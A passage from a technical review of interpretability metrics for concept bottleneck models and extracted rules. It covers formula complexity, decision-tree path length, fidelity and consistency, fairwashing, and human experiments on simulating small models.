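The oldest is George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two", and the 9 presumably comes from the top of that range. Nelson Cowan's 2001 paper revises Miller's number to about four, which would lower the line by more than half. The third, a 2014 review by Ma, Husain and Bays, discusses the view that working memory is a limited resource that people spread over however many items they need to remember. On that view, there is no fixed number at which to draw a line.

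The bigger problem is that remembering items and reading a formula are different tasks. In a typical memory experiment, people have to keep items in mind after they disappear, while someone reading a formula can look at it and check one condition at a time. Memory researchers also count items that a person has grouped together as one chunk, while the complexity score counts every condition separately. The formula with 50 conditions means "a 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and no other digit", which most people would grasp at once. Barbiero and colleagues single out their digit formulas as the only ones that match the logically correct answer, although these formulas far exceed their own limit.

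Neither paper tested the limit on people. The entropy paper's six metrics (accuracy of the model, accuracy of the formula, complexity, fidelity, extraction time and consistency between runs) are all measured by computer. Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge that their complexity score simulates how hard a formula would be for a human. They also cite the same three papers when they suggest giving each neuron between 2 and 9 incoming connections, which applies a finding about memory to network architecture. Nine could still be a reasonable limit for some reading task, but these papers give no evidence for it.

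### Choices that change the count

The standard method for simplifying rules, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, finds two rules that are identical except that one requires a concept and the other forbids it, then merges them and drops that concept. For example, "person and nose, or nose without person" becomes "nose". This reduced the waterbird head's truth table from nine conditions to four.

The formula for even digits doesn't shrink this way. Its rule for 2 requires "is a 2" and forbids "is a 4", and its rule for 4 does the reverse, so the two differ in two places and cannot merge. A person can shorten it anyway, knowing that each image shows exactly one digit:

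| Formula for "even" | Rules | Conditions per rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for each even digit, forbidding the other nine digits | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| No odd digit is present | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Some even digit is present | 5 | 1 | 5 |

All three formulas agree whenever exactly one digit concept is present. Ciravegna and colleagues report the first for one of their networks and the second for another. The algorithm can find the short versions only if the user specifies that combinations missing from the data don't matter. This makes the formula ten times shorter, but its output for those combinations is arbitrary. For example, if the model detects no digit, the second formula gives "even" and the third does not.

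**Thresholds.** Both papers count a concept as present if its score is at least 0.5. Suppose a network has labelled four photographs:

| Photograph | Webbed feet | Long bill | Network's label | Rounded at 0.5 | Rounded at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | waterbird | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | waterbird | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | not a waterbird | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | not a waterbird | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

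The same network can produce formulas of different lengths depending on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the two waterbirds produce different rows, which simplification merges into "webbed feet", a single condition. With a threshold of 0.3, they produce the same row, and the formula becomes "webbed feet and long bill", which has two conditions.

A decision tree that works on soft scores chooses its own thresholds, which can be strange. In the tree that Barbiero and colleagues trained on the digits, one condition requires the score for "is a 9" to be below 0.0000197. Most people would read this as "not a 9", but a digit with a score of 0.001 fails the condition even though nobody would call it a 9. This still counts as one condition.

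In *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022), Azzolin, Longa and colleagues use an entropy-based network to explain models that classify graphs, such as molecules. To make the formulas easier to read, they leave out all negated conditions and ask the reader to assume that any concept a rule doesn't mention is absent. For molecules, one class has the formula "P1, or P0 and P1" and the other has "P0". Taken literally, these formulas put a molecule with both concepts in both classes. With the negated conditions restored, the second formula is "P0 and not P1", so that molecule belongs only to the first class. In their largest example, nine rules over six concepts have 17 conditions as printed and 54 in full.

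Barbiero and colleagues trained their network on V-Dem with twelve combinations of settings. Average complexity ranged from 1.6 to 3.3, while accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 94.9%. One combination used the same settings as their main experiment but had a complexity of 1.6 instead of 3.1, so differences of this size between methods may mean little.

**Order.** In an ordered list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed:

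1. If webbed feet and long bill, waterbird.
2. Otherwise, if hooked bill and talons, land bird.
3. Otherwise, if long legs and white belly, waterbird.
4. Otherwise, land bird.

This list has six conditions as written. Turning it into unordered rules for "waterbird" means adding to rule 3 the requirement that rules 1 and 2 failed. Rule 1 can fail in two ways (no webbed feet or no long bill), and so can rule 2, so rule 3 becomes four rules with four conditions each. Together with rule 1, that makes 18 conditions. They can be simplified to 8, because a bird that satisfies rule 1 is a waterbird anyway, so rule 3 doesn't need to require that rule 1 failed.

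Longer lists grow much faster. If every rule has two conditions and no concept appears twice, the tenth rule alone expands into 512 rules with 11 conditions each, or 5,632 conditions in total. This is probably why Bayesian rule lists, which are ordered, have an average complexity of 1,352 on the digits in both papers, although the researchers allowed at most two conditions in each mined rule. A person would more likely read the original list from the top. Someone who stops at the tenth rule checks at most 20 conditions, which is more than the two in that rule but far fewer than the 5,632 in its expanded form.

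### Short rules for each example

Some heads select or build a rule for each input instead of using a fixed rule set. In the memory-based head by Debot and colleagues, a neural network selects the rule from a learned rulebook. In the Deep Concept Reasoner, a 2023 design by Barbiero and others, neural networks build each rule from scratch by determining which concepts are relevant and whether each should be present or absent.

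A paper can accurately report that such rules are short even when the full set of rules is large. Suppose 1,000 photographs each come with a rule of four conditions. The average rule length is four whether the photographs share ten rules, with 40 conditions in total, or each has its own rule, with 4,000 in total.

Ciravegna and colleagues provide some evidence of how long formulas become when per-example rules are merged. One of their networks is built from ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. For any one input, the active units act as a single linear function, so each concept has one overall weight. The rule for that input uses only the concepts with the largest weights. Another input may activate different units, and its rule may then use different concepts. When the researchers merged these rules into one formula per bird species, the formulas averaged 60.6 conditions,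 compared with 14.7 for another of their networks, which fixes one set of concepts per class before any extraction. The two networks were almost equally accurate (92.3% and 92.2%). The per-example rules also gave longer formulas on the intensive-care records and V-Dem, but slightly shorter ones on the digits. Merging doesn't always make a formula longer, since many inputs can share a rule.

A fixed rulebook is better for someone who must approve a model before use, because they can check every rule in it. A model that writes a new rule for each input has no complete list to check. Even with ten concepts, each of which a rule can require, forbid or ignore, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules, and the next input may produce one that nobody has seen. In both designs, the rule count leaves out the neural network that picks or writes the rule. The user can verify that a rule leads to the stated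 label, but cannot simulate the head for a new input without knowing which rule the network will pick or write.

### Depth, leaves and average path length

The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf, so it gives the work in the worst case. The number of leaves is closer to the size of the whole, since each leaf ends a separate path. Neither shows how much work a typical decision takes. For that, researchers can use the average path length, weighted by how often inputs take each path:

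average path length = Σ p(ℓ) · d(ℓ)

where ℓ runs over the leaves, p(ℓ) is the share of inputs that end at leaf ℓ, and d(ℓ) is the number of tests on the way there.

The waterbird tree has depth 3 and four leaves. If all eight possible birds are equally common, half of them lack webbed feet and need one test, a quarter need two, and a quarter need three. The average number of tests is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75. If 90% of the birds lack webbed feet, and half of the rest have a long bill, the average drops to 1.15 although the tree is unchanged. An average from one dataset may therefore not apply to another. It can also hide long paths for unusual inputs, and people may most want to check the decisions on those inputs.

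Trees have a further problem with alternatives that share no concepts. Suppose a waterbird must have either webbed feet and a long bill, or long legs and a white belly. A rule set needs two rules for this, with four conditions in total. A tree that tests webbed feet first and then the bill needs the same subtree for legs and belly in two places, once for birds without webbed feet and once for birds with webbed feet but no long bill. The tree has depth 4, seven leaves and an average path length of 2.625 if all combinations are equally common. Turning each path to "waterbird" into a rule gives three rules with nine conditions in total.

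Each additional pair of concepts makes this worse, because the tree needs two copies of everything below the new pair. With k pairs, the tree has 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 leaves. Five pairs give 63 leaves, while the rule set has five rules.

### Tests that the decision did not need

This example is a version of one by Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*. They used it to show that a path can contain tests that have no bearing on the answer. These are all seven paths:

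| Path | Label | Tests made | Findings that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet, long bill | waterbird | 2 | both |
| Webbed feet, no long bill, long legs, white belly | waterbird | 4 | long legs, white belly |
| Webbed feet, no long bill, long legs, no white belly | not a waterbird | 4 | no long bill, no white belly |
| Webbed feet, no long bill, no long legs | not a waterbird | 3 | no long bill, no long legs |
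| No webbed feet, long legs, white belly | waterbird | 3 | long legs, white belly |
| No webbed feet, long legs, no white belly | not a waterbird | 3 | no webbed feet, no white belly |
| No webbed feet, no long legs | not a waterbird | 2 | both |

Two findings are always enough, but five of the seven paths contain more. Izza and colleagues prove that the gap between the number of tests on a path and the number needed has no upper limit. For a function of this kind with n concepts, a path can contain n tests when two are enough. Removing any of the tree's nodes would make it wrong, so the extra tests aren't the result of a badly built tree.

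An algorithm can find the unnecessary tests on a path by provisionally dropping each test in turn. If the remaining findings still rule out every leaf with a different label, the algorithm leaves the test out. Otherwise, it puts the test back. On the second path in the table, it can drop the webbed feet and then the bill, because every leaf for "not a waterbird" requires either no long legs or no white belly. It cannot also drop the legs, because a bird with webbed feet, no long bill and no long legs is not a waterbird.

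*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that this takes little time even for large trees. Nothing more can be dropped from the resulting list, though dropping in a different order might have produced a shorter one.

Unnecessary tests are common in practice. For many of the datasets in the 2020 experiments, most paths contained them, and in some trees such paths covered up to 98% of all possible inputs. The 2022 paper also reports them in textbook examples and in trees that an algorithm had proved to be optimal. Only a very restricted class of functions has trees without them. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations.

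That conclusion depends on what the reader is doing. Path length is the right measure for someone who follows the tree from the root, because they don't know in advance which tests will matter and have to make all four on the second path. Someone who wants to know why a bird got its label needs only two findings, and the other two may mislead them into thinking that the feet and bill mattered. For counterfactual questions, the number of leaves is more relevant. The 2022 paper shows that each smallest set of changes that would alter the label corresponds to a path with a different label, so there can't be more such sets than paths.

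### Sums of small trees

One way to avoid repeated subtrees is to use several small trees and add up their outputs. For the same waterbird definition, one tree could output 1 if a bird has webbed feet and a long bill, and another could output 1 if it has long legs and a white belly. The label is "waterbird" if the sum is at least 1. Each tree has three leaves, so five pairs of concepts would need 15 leaves instead of 63.

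The FIGS (Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums) algorithm learns such sums. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) applied it to concepts in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*. They start with a trained concept bottleneck model and round its concept scores to present or absent. FIGS then learns trees that reproduce the scores the original head gives to each class. On the bird photographs, this produced 30 trees with a maximum depth of 3 and 200 "rules". Accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 79.8% for the original linear head. For two text datasets, where the original head was a small transformer, they obtained 50 trees with 154 rules. On the dataset that sorts news articles by topic, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 88.8%.

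These numbers are easy to misread. The FIGS software calls each split in a tree a "rule", while a rule in a rule set is a complete AND of conditions. A depth of 3 describes only one tree. To simulate the head for one bird, a reader has to go through all 30 trees, with up to 90 tests in total, and then add 30 contributions for each of the 200 species. The single tree by Schwartz and colleagues for the same species needs at most eight tests, but it passes many photographs to another network. A single tree of depth 8 that Shen and colleagues trained for comparison was much less accurate than the sum of trees.

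The rule count understates how much the leaves contain. The 30 trees have 200 splits in total, which gives 230 leaves, and each leaf holds a contribution for every species, or about 46,000 numbers in all. By this count, the model is larger than the linear head it is meant to explain, which had 22,400 weights. It is still much smaller than XGBoost, another tree-based method, which needed 6,000 trees for the same accuracy, as Shen and colleagues point out.

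To answer a counterfactual question, the reader also has to find every tree that tests the changed concept. Several trees can test "long bill", for example, and changing it may alter the contribution of each.

Shen and colleagues mainly use the trees to choose which concepts a person should check. For each photograph, they rank the trees by how much each tree's contribution varies between species. The person then looks at the picture and confirms or corrects the concepts on the highest-ranked paths, at most three per path, without needing to read the other trees. On the birds, the sum of trees overtook the linear head once a person had corrected three of these groups of concepts.

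## Agreement between extracted rules and the model

An extracted formula can be short and still describe the network badly. To check, researchers give both the same inputs and count how often the outputs match. For N inputs,

fidelity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{r(cᵢ) = f(cᵢ)}

where cᵢ is the list of concept scores for input i, f(cᵢ) is the network's label, and r(cᵢ) is the formula's label.

Fidelity does not depend on the correct labels. The accuracy of the model is the share of inputs on which f gives the correct label, and the accuracy of the rules is the share on which r does. A formula that reproduces every output of an inaccurate network, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity but low accuracy.

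The model's accuracy, the rules' accuracy and fidelity constrain each other. If the model has accuracy a and the rules have accuracy b, both are right on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the inputs, so fidelity can't be lower than that. A network and a rule set that are each 95% accurate agree at least 90% of the time, even if someone wrote the rules without ever seeing the network.

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from language models that classify texts rather than from concept heads. Its rules add up the weights of 16 yes-or-no variables, which a program reads from the classifier's internal states and names after words. Over six tasks, the rules agreed with the classifiers on an average of 88.8% of new texts. When the researchers kept the variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's outputs, agreement was 88.7%.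 Most of the agreement therefore didn't depend on fitting the weights to the classifier.

A stricter test measures agreement only on inputs the model gets wrong, where the rules and the model can't agree by both being right. *NN2Rules* (2022) reports fidelity on these inputs separately. Gao and colleagues' rules gave the same wrong answer as the classifiers on 66.2% of the 281 texts the classifiers got wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

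Some papers use "fidelity" for a different comparison. Azzolin and colleagues train an entropy-based network to imitate a graph model, then extract a formula from the imitation. Their fidelity score compares the imitation with the graph model, while their accuracy scores, 0.98, 0.83 and 0.84 on three datasets, compare the formulas with the correct labels. Neither measures how well the formula agrees with the graph model, which a reader of the formula would want to know.

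### TREPAN and the network as oracle

Fidelity comes from research on extracting rules from neural networks. TREPAN, an influential early method that Craven and Shavlik developed in the 1990s, grows a decision tree that imitates a trained network. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer training examples at each deeper node, because each test divides them. *X-TREPAN* (2015) explains that TREPAN avoids this by using the network as an "oracle" that can label any input. When too few real examples reach a node, TREPAN generates artificial ones for the network to label. It also expands the tree in an unusual order, starting with the node where a split would raise fidelity the most.

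TREPAN learns only from the network's outputs. The extraction method of Barbiero and colleagues also uses the network's weights to determine which concepts a formula may mention.

TREPAC, a later method in the same line of work, adds a statistical guarantee called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With enough queries, the extracted decision tree will very probably disagree with the model on no more than a chosen share of inputs. The guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the queries, and it limits how many disagreements there are but not where they occur. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies TREPAC to language models to study gender bias.

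### When the rules are the model

Fidelity is informative only if the rules are separate from the model. If a rule list makes the prediction itself, its fidelity is always 1 because it is being compared with itself. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for classifying explanation methods, distinguishes this kind of rule list from a tree that approximates another model, although the two can look identical when written out.

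This holds for a tree of any size. Barbiero and colleagues therefore didn't compute fidelity for decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, which they call "trivially rule-based". Their tree for the bird species averaged 45.92 conditions per species, compared with 3.74 for the entropy-based network, yet the tree would score higher on fidelity. A score of 1 means that someone who applies the rules correctly will get the model's answer, but it doesn't measure how long that takes or how often people make mistakes.

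The guarantee also applies only to the exact rules the model uses. In the digit tree, for example, reading the tiny threshold on "is a 9" as "not a 9" creates a new explanation, which may have lower fidelity.

### Fidelity and consistency of the entropy-based networks

Barbiero and colleagues compared their formulas with those from the ψ network, an earlier design that allows each neuron only three or four inputs. They also measured consistency, which is how often the same concepts appear in the formulas when they train the model again on different parts of the data. All numbers are percentages:

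| Dataset | Fidelity, entropy-based | Fidelity, ψ network | Consistency, entropy-based | Consistency, tree | Consistency, Bayesian rule list | Consistency, ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II (intensive care) | 79.11 | 51.63 | 28.75 | 40.49 | 30.48 | 27.62 |
| V-Dem (political regimes) | 90.90 | 69.67 | 46.25 | 72.00 | 73.33 | 38.00 |
| MNIST (even or odd digits) | 99.63 | 65.68 | 100.00 | 41.67 | 100.00 | 96.00 |
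| CUB (bird species) | 99.86 | 77.34 | 35.52 | 21.47 | 42.86 | 41.43 |

The researchers call the fidelity results "out-of-distribution", but they describe testing on ordinary held-out data. They split each dataset into five parts, trained on some and tested on the rest, so the results don't show whether a formula would still match the network on patients from another hospital. Even on patients from the same database, the intensive-care formulas give a different prediction from the network about one time in five.

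Consistency also needs careful interpretation, because its lowest possible value probably isn't zero. *Logic explanation metrics*, part of the documentation for the researchers' software library PyTorch Explain, describes a consistency score that averages the share of formulas containing each concept. If "webbed feet" appears in all five formulas, and "long bill" and "white belly" in two each, the shares are 100%, 40% and 40%, so consistency is 60%. If every concept appeared in just one formula, the score would still be 20%. Assuming the paper used this calculation, the 28.75% for intensive care is close to the minimum.

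The birds have the highest fidelity in the table but a consistency of only 35.52%. Each formula closely matches its own network, but retraining changes many of the concepts in it. The networks may rely on different concepts each time, or bird concepts may overlap so much that many selections of them work equally well. The consistency score can't distinguish these cases, and either one is a reason not to treat a single formula as *the* explanation of how the model recognises a species.

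### The rule "never a cardinal"

High fidelity is easy to get when a label is rare. Suppose a head sorts 10,000 photographs evenly into 200 species, so that it labels 50 of them (0.5%) "cardinal". The rule "never a cardinal" agrees with the head on the other 9,950, which gives a fidelity of 99.5%. Here it is alongside two rules that at least try to identify cardinals:

| Rule | Fidelity | Share of the head's cardinals that the rule finds | Share of the rule's cardinals that the head confirms | Balanced agreement | Cohen's kappa |
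|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never a cardinal | 99.5% | 0% | (none) | 50% | 0 |
| Finds 40 of the 50 and adds 10 other birds | 99.8% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Finds all 50 and adds 100 other birds | 99.0% | 100% | 33% | 99.5% | 0.50 |

Plain fidelity ranks the third rule below the one that never identifies a cardinal. Balanced agreement corrects this by averaging the agreement on photographs that the head labels as cardinals with the agreement on all the others. But it ranks the third rule first, even though the head gives a different label to two out of three birds that this rule labels as cardinals. A paper would do better to report, for each class, both shares in the middle columns.

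Cohen's kappa is a better measure for the example. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the rule and the head gave each answer as often as they do, but independently of each other. The rule "never a cardinal" has a kappa of zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules to describe networks that make predictions from tables, requires an average kappa of at least 0.8 across 49 datasets.

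This problem may affect the 99.86% for birds. The paper's definition of fidelity doesn't specify how to combine 200 species, and the software library tests each formula for one class at a time. If the paper averaged plain agreement over the species, the formulas disagree with the network on an average of 0.14% of photographs, compared with about 0.5% for formulas that never hold. That is an improvement, but much less impressive than 99.86% sounds. The ψ network's 77.34% would then be far below the roughly 99.5% scored by formulas that never hold.

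Another remedy is to make the rules choose one label among all 200, as the head does. A rule that always gives the same answer then agrees with the head only 0.5% of the time. Choosing among all the labels also shows where formulas overlap or leave gaps, which testing one class at a time can miss.

### Where the disagreements fall

Even with balanced classes, average agreement can be high while the rules are useless in some region of the inputs. *ReasonX* (2026) reports a separate fidelity for each leaf of an approximating tree, which is the estimated probability that the model assigns the leaf's label to an input that reaches it. Someone reading a single decision can then see how far to trust the path that led to it.

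Disagreements are also likely to cluster near the decision boundary, where a small change in the scores changes the label. For example, the linear waterbird head disagrees with the logical rule about a bird that scores 1 for webbed feet and 0.3 for each of the other concepts, because its total of 2.6 is just above the threshold of 2.5. If 50 out of 1,000 photographs are like this and the other 950 have scores close to 0 or 1, fidelity is 95% overall but 0% among photographs whose total is within 0.2 of the threshold.

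It therefore makes sense to report agreement separately for inputs where the two highest class totals are close. For counterfactual questions, researchers could also change one concept at a time and count how often the rules and the model agree on whether the label changes. Ordinary fidelity does not include these altered inputs.

### The top five concepts as an explanation

Linear heads have no formula to extract, but papers and user interfaces often explain a head's decision by listing the five concepts that contributed most. If the head uses more than five concepts, this list is also an approximation and can be more or less faithful to the head.

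Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs. For each species, they kept the five weights with the largest absolute values, set the rest to zero, and compared the predictions with those of the full head:

| Model | Trained at NEC=5 | Predictions that changed | Fidelity of the five-weight version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | yes | 0.12% | 99.88% |
| Label-Free CBM | no | 49.21% | 50.79% |
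| LaBo | no | 81.40% | 18.60% |
| LM4CV | no | 98.34% | 1.66% |

For the last three models, this is strong evidence against relying on a list of the top five concepts. In one photograph, Label-Free CBM's top five concepts contributed 7.10 to the predicted class and the rest contributed 4.22. LaBo's top five for the same photograph contributed 0.02 each and the rest contributed 41.25 together, so the top five made up about a quarter of one percent of the total.

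VLG-CBM's result is much less informative, because its head already had an average of five nonzero weights per class. If every class had exactly five, there would be nothing to remove and fidelity would be 1 by construction. The 0.12% comes from the few classes with more than five. Any of the other models would probably do almost as well after training at NEC=5, but they would be less accurate. The test is a good reason to train a head to be sparse instead of shortening its explanation afterwards, but it is little evidence that VLG-CBM has better concepts.

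The test also differs from the explanation a user sees. It keeps the same five weights per species for every photograph, while an explanation usually lists the five largest products of score and weight for one photograph. The five-weight head also compares totals for all 200 species, which the user doesn't see.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise a more general version of this problem for methods that find concepts inside ordinary image networks. Measuring agreement requires turning the explanation into a prediction. They argue that this step should be about as simple as the reasoning expected of a reader, and should use everything the reader sees. Two earlier measures instead reconstruct the network's internal state from the concepts, then use the original network to compute the prediction. Neither uses the importance scores shown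 to the reader, so an explanation with random importance scores would score just as well. Kumar and Ahuja use a simple weighted sum and count errors on every class. In their tests, only this measure fell as they made the explanations more random.

### The same answers for different reasons

Rules can match a model's outputs without matching how it produces them. With concept heads, this can happen when the label depends on more than the concept scores. A concept embedding model (CEM), for example, gives its head a list of numbers for each concept as well as a score, so a rule based only on the scores leaves out any other information in those numbers.

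Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how well a simple rule could describe a CEM. The rule rounds the 112 concept scores to present or absent, then picks the species whose standard concept list has the fewest mismatches. It agreed with the model on 79.50% of photographs. A linear classifier trained on the unrounded scores was right 69.68% of the time, compared with 76.91% for the model's own head. The same kind of classifier reached 74.98% when given the longer lists of numbers. Some of the information behind the labels thus seems to bypass the scores, so no formula about concepts can capture it.

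They then blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. On a scale from 0 to 1, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A rule based on those scores would often have given the same answer as before. Agreement on intact photographs can therefore overstate agreement on altered ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* tests for this kind of failure by requiring a rule to still match the model after researchers disable the components that the rule doesn't mention.

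The reasons can differ even when the label depends on the scores alone, because a score may not measure what its name suggests. Saralajew and colleagues also built a model that computes each score from a small patch of the photograph, so they could see which patch mattered. They trained it on labels that were the same for every photograph of a species. For concepts about the head, the strongest patch was near the head 80% of the time, but for concepts about the legs, it was near the legs only 3% of the time. For body, wing and tail concepts, it was mostly near the head. The formula "medium size and buff legs" for the rhinoceros auklet could match such a model perfectly even if the score for "buff legs" came from the bird's face. Fidelity compares only labels, so renaming every concept at random wouldn't change it.

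Training for higher fidelity can make the evidence less faithful. Gao and colleagues trained a small text model to predict their variables directly from a text, then applied the same fixed rules to its predictions. The results agreed with the original classifiers 91.1% of the time. When they also trained the text model to match the classifiers' final answers, agreement rose to 93.3%, but the model didn't reproduce the original variables any better. The predicted variables had shifted toward values that led the rules to the classifiers' answers, which closely resembles leakage.

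### Fairwashing

Someone can also exploit the fact that rules can match a model's answers without matching its reasons. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues started with unfair models trained on two real datasets, one about income and one about whether defendants reoffend. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short rule lists that agree with the model but treat two groups more equally. It found high-fidelity lists that were considerably less unfair than the models. The owner of an unfair model could show such a list to an auditor as the model's reasoning.

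A rule can agree with a model on most applicants and still miss a difference in how the model treats two groups. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a loan, and 100 people in each group have a high income. The model approves all 100 high-income men but only 60 of the high-income women, and rejects everyone else. The rule "approve if income is high" agrees with the model on 960 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 96%. The rule approves 20% of each group, while the model approves 20% of the men and 12% of the women. All 40 disagreements are high-income women whom the model rejected.

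The arithmetic applies to any property that someone checks on the rules. If the rules always have the property and their fidelity is F, the model can violate it on at most a share 1 − F of all inputs. But within a group that makes up a share q of the inputs, the model can violate it for up to (1 − F)/q of the members. High-income women are 10% of the applicants, so the limit for them is 0.04/0.10 = 40%, and the model reaches that limit. At 99% fidelity, a model could still violate the property for every member of a group that makes up 1% of the inputs. Someone who must approve a model therefore can't rely on an extracted list to guarantee that the model meets a requirement, even if every rule in the list meets it.

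Reporting fidelity by group would expose the problem in the loan example, where the rules agree with the model for 100% of men, 92% of women and 60% of high-income women. But an auditor has to know which groups to check and needs access to the model's decisions. In a follow-up paper, *Characterizing the Risk of Fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and colleagues found that misleading explanations can also generalize to people outside the group used to create them. They suggest measuring how much unfairness varies among all explanations with high fidelity. If the range is wide, the choice of explanation could hide much of the model's unfairness.

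The model's owner can manipulate the model instead of the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja describe an earlier attack in which a model relied on an undesirable feature for realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that explanation methods use to probe it. A method like TREPAN, which queries the network with artificial examples, could be vulnerable to the same attack.

An organisation can avoid these problems by discarding the network and using the extracted rules to make the decisions. Auditors then check the same rules that applicants face, and any loss from simplifying the network appears as lower accuracy, which is easier to measure than a difference between the rules' reasons and the network's.

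## Experiments on simulating and verifying models of different sizes

An auditor who checks the same rules that make the decisions doesn't have to worry about fidelity, but still has to work through those rules without mistakes. Counts of weights, rules and levels are supposed to indicate how hard that is. Several research groups have tested this by giving people small models, none of them concept heads, and measuring how quickly and accurately people could use them.

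### Rule sets about aliens

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments on rule sets. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), a conference paper, also describes these experiments. Participants saw rules that supposedly predicted what an alien would like to eat or, in the clinical version, which medicine would help it. They had no prior knowledge about aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question was about a new alien, which discouraged participants from carrying anything over from the previous question.

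For example, a line might state that if an alien is calm, or is nodding in sunny weather, it wants spices, or vegetables with grains. A dictionary next to the rules listed which foods count as grains. Participants received three observations about an alien and answered simulation, verification and counterfactual questions about what to recommend.

Two experiments, one with food and one with medicine, varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of items in each line's output (2 or 5). Another two introduced 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, much as a bird model might define "wader" as "long legs and long bill" and then use "wader" in several rules. Half of the time, each concept had a name and its own line; otherwise, the rules spelled out its definition wherever it came up. The last two experiments varied how often the relevant inputs appeared in the rule set, from 2 to 5 times.

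The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 367. They excluded nearly all of the others for failing the practice questions. The table shows the average effect of each change on response time, counting only correct answers. Asterisks mark effects that remain significant after a correction for the number of tests:

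| Change to the rule set | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s* | +1.0 s |
| One more item in each output | +2.4 s* | +1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 s* | +5.9 s* |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 s* | −7.9 s* |
| One more repetition of the relevant inputs | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

The text of both papers describes the effects of lines and output items as significant only for food, but the p-values in their tables show that they were significant only for medicine.

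Participants took 8 or 9 seconds longer with ten lines than with two, and about 24 seconds longer with five intermediate concepts than with one. The researchers designed the questions so that participants had to work out every intermediate concept, but participants could skip lines that didn't mention the alien's observations. The extra second per line is probably mostly time spent scanning the line, while the six seconds per concept include time spent evaluating the concept. The difference therefore doesn't show that one concept is as hard to read as six lines.

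People were slower when the concepts had names, which the researchers didn't expect. This may be partly because each named concept adds a line. With three concepts on average, the added lines would explain about 3 of the 8 to 13 extra seconds, and looking up definitions may explain the rest. The familiarity of the concepts may also matter. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

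The number of conditions can therefore be a misleading measure of readability. If four rules all require "long legs and long bill", replacing these two conditions with "wader" reduces the total from eight conditions to six, including the two in the definition of "wader". Based on this experiment, readers might take longer with the shorter version.

The results support using the number of rules as a rough guide to reading time, at least up to ten rules. They give less support for counting the conditions in each rule, because the researchers lengthened only the outputs, and a rule in a concept head usually has a single label as its output. They didn't lengthen the inputs because people could quickly scan them for relevant terms. Repetition had no significant effect on response time, although some methods for learning rule sets penalise overlap between rules to make the sets more readable.

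None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any extra difficulty probably showed up as longer response times. They expect that under a time limit, some of that difficulty would show up as errors instead.

The type of question often mattered more than the size of the rule set. Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation, and the difference was significant in four of the six experiments. This is surprising, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Lage and colleagues think that participants simulated the answer first and then compared it with the recommendation. The design may also have contributed, because any combination that fit the rules counted as a correct simulation, while verification meant checking two recommended items.

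People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and they got more of them wrong. In the two experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter (medicine) and a fifth (food) of the odds for simulation. If people got 90% of the simulation questions right, they would get 69% of the counterfactual questions right in the medicine experiment and 62% in the food experiment. The changed observation always led to a different line of the rule set, so participants had to work through two lines instead of one.

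### Apartment prices with two or eight weights

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants, again from Mechanical Turk, estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

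The price is a single weighted sum, as in a linear head with one output. A person simulates the two-feature model from its weights by adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. Those who had a model then guessed its predictions for new apartments. People who saw two weights came closest. People who saw all eight weights did worst of the four groups, even worse than those who saw no weights, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same results.

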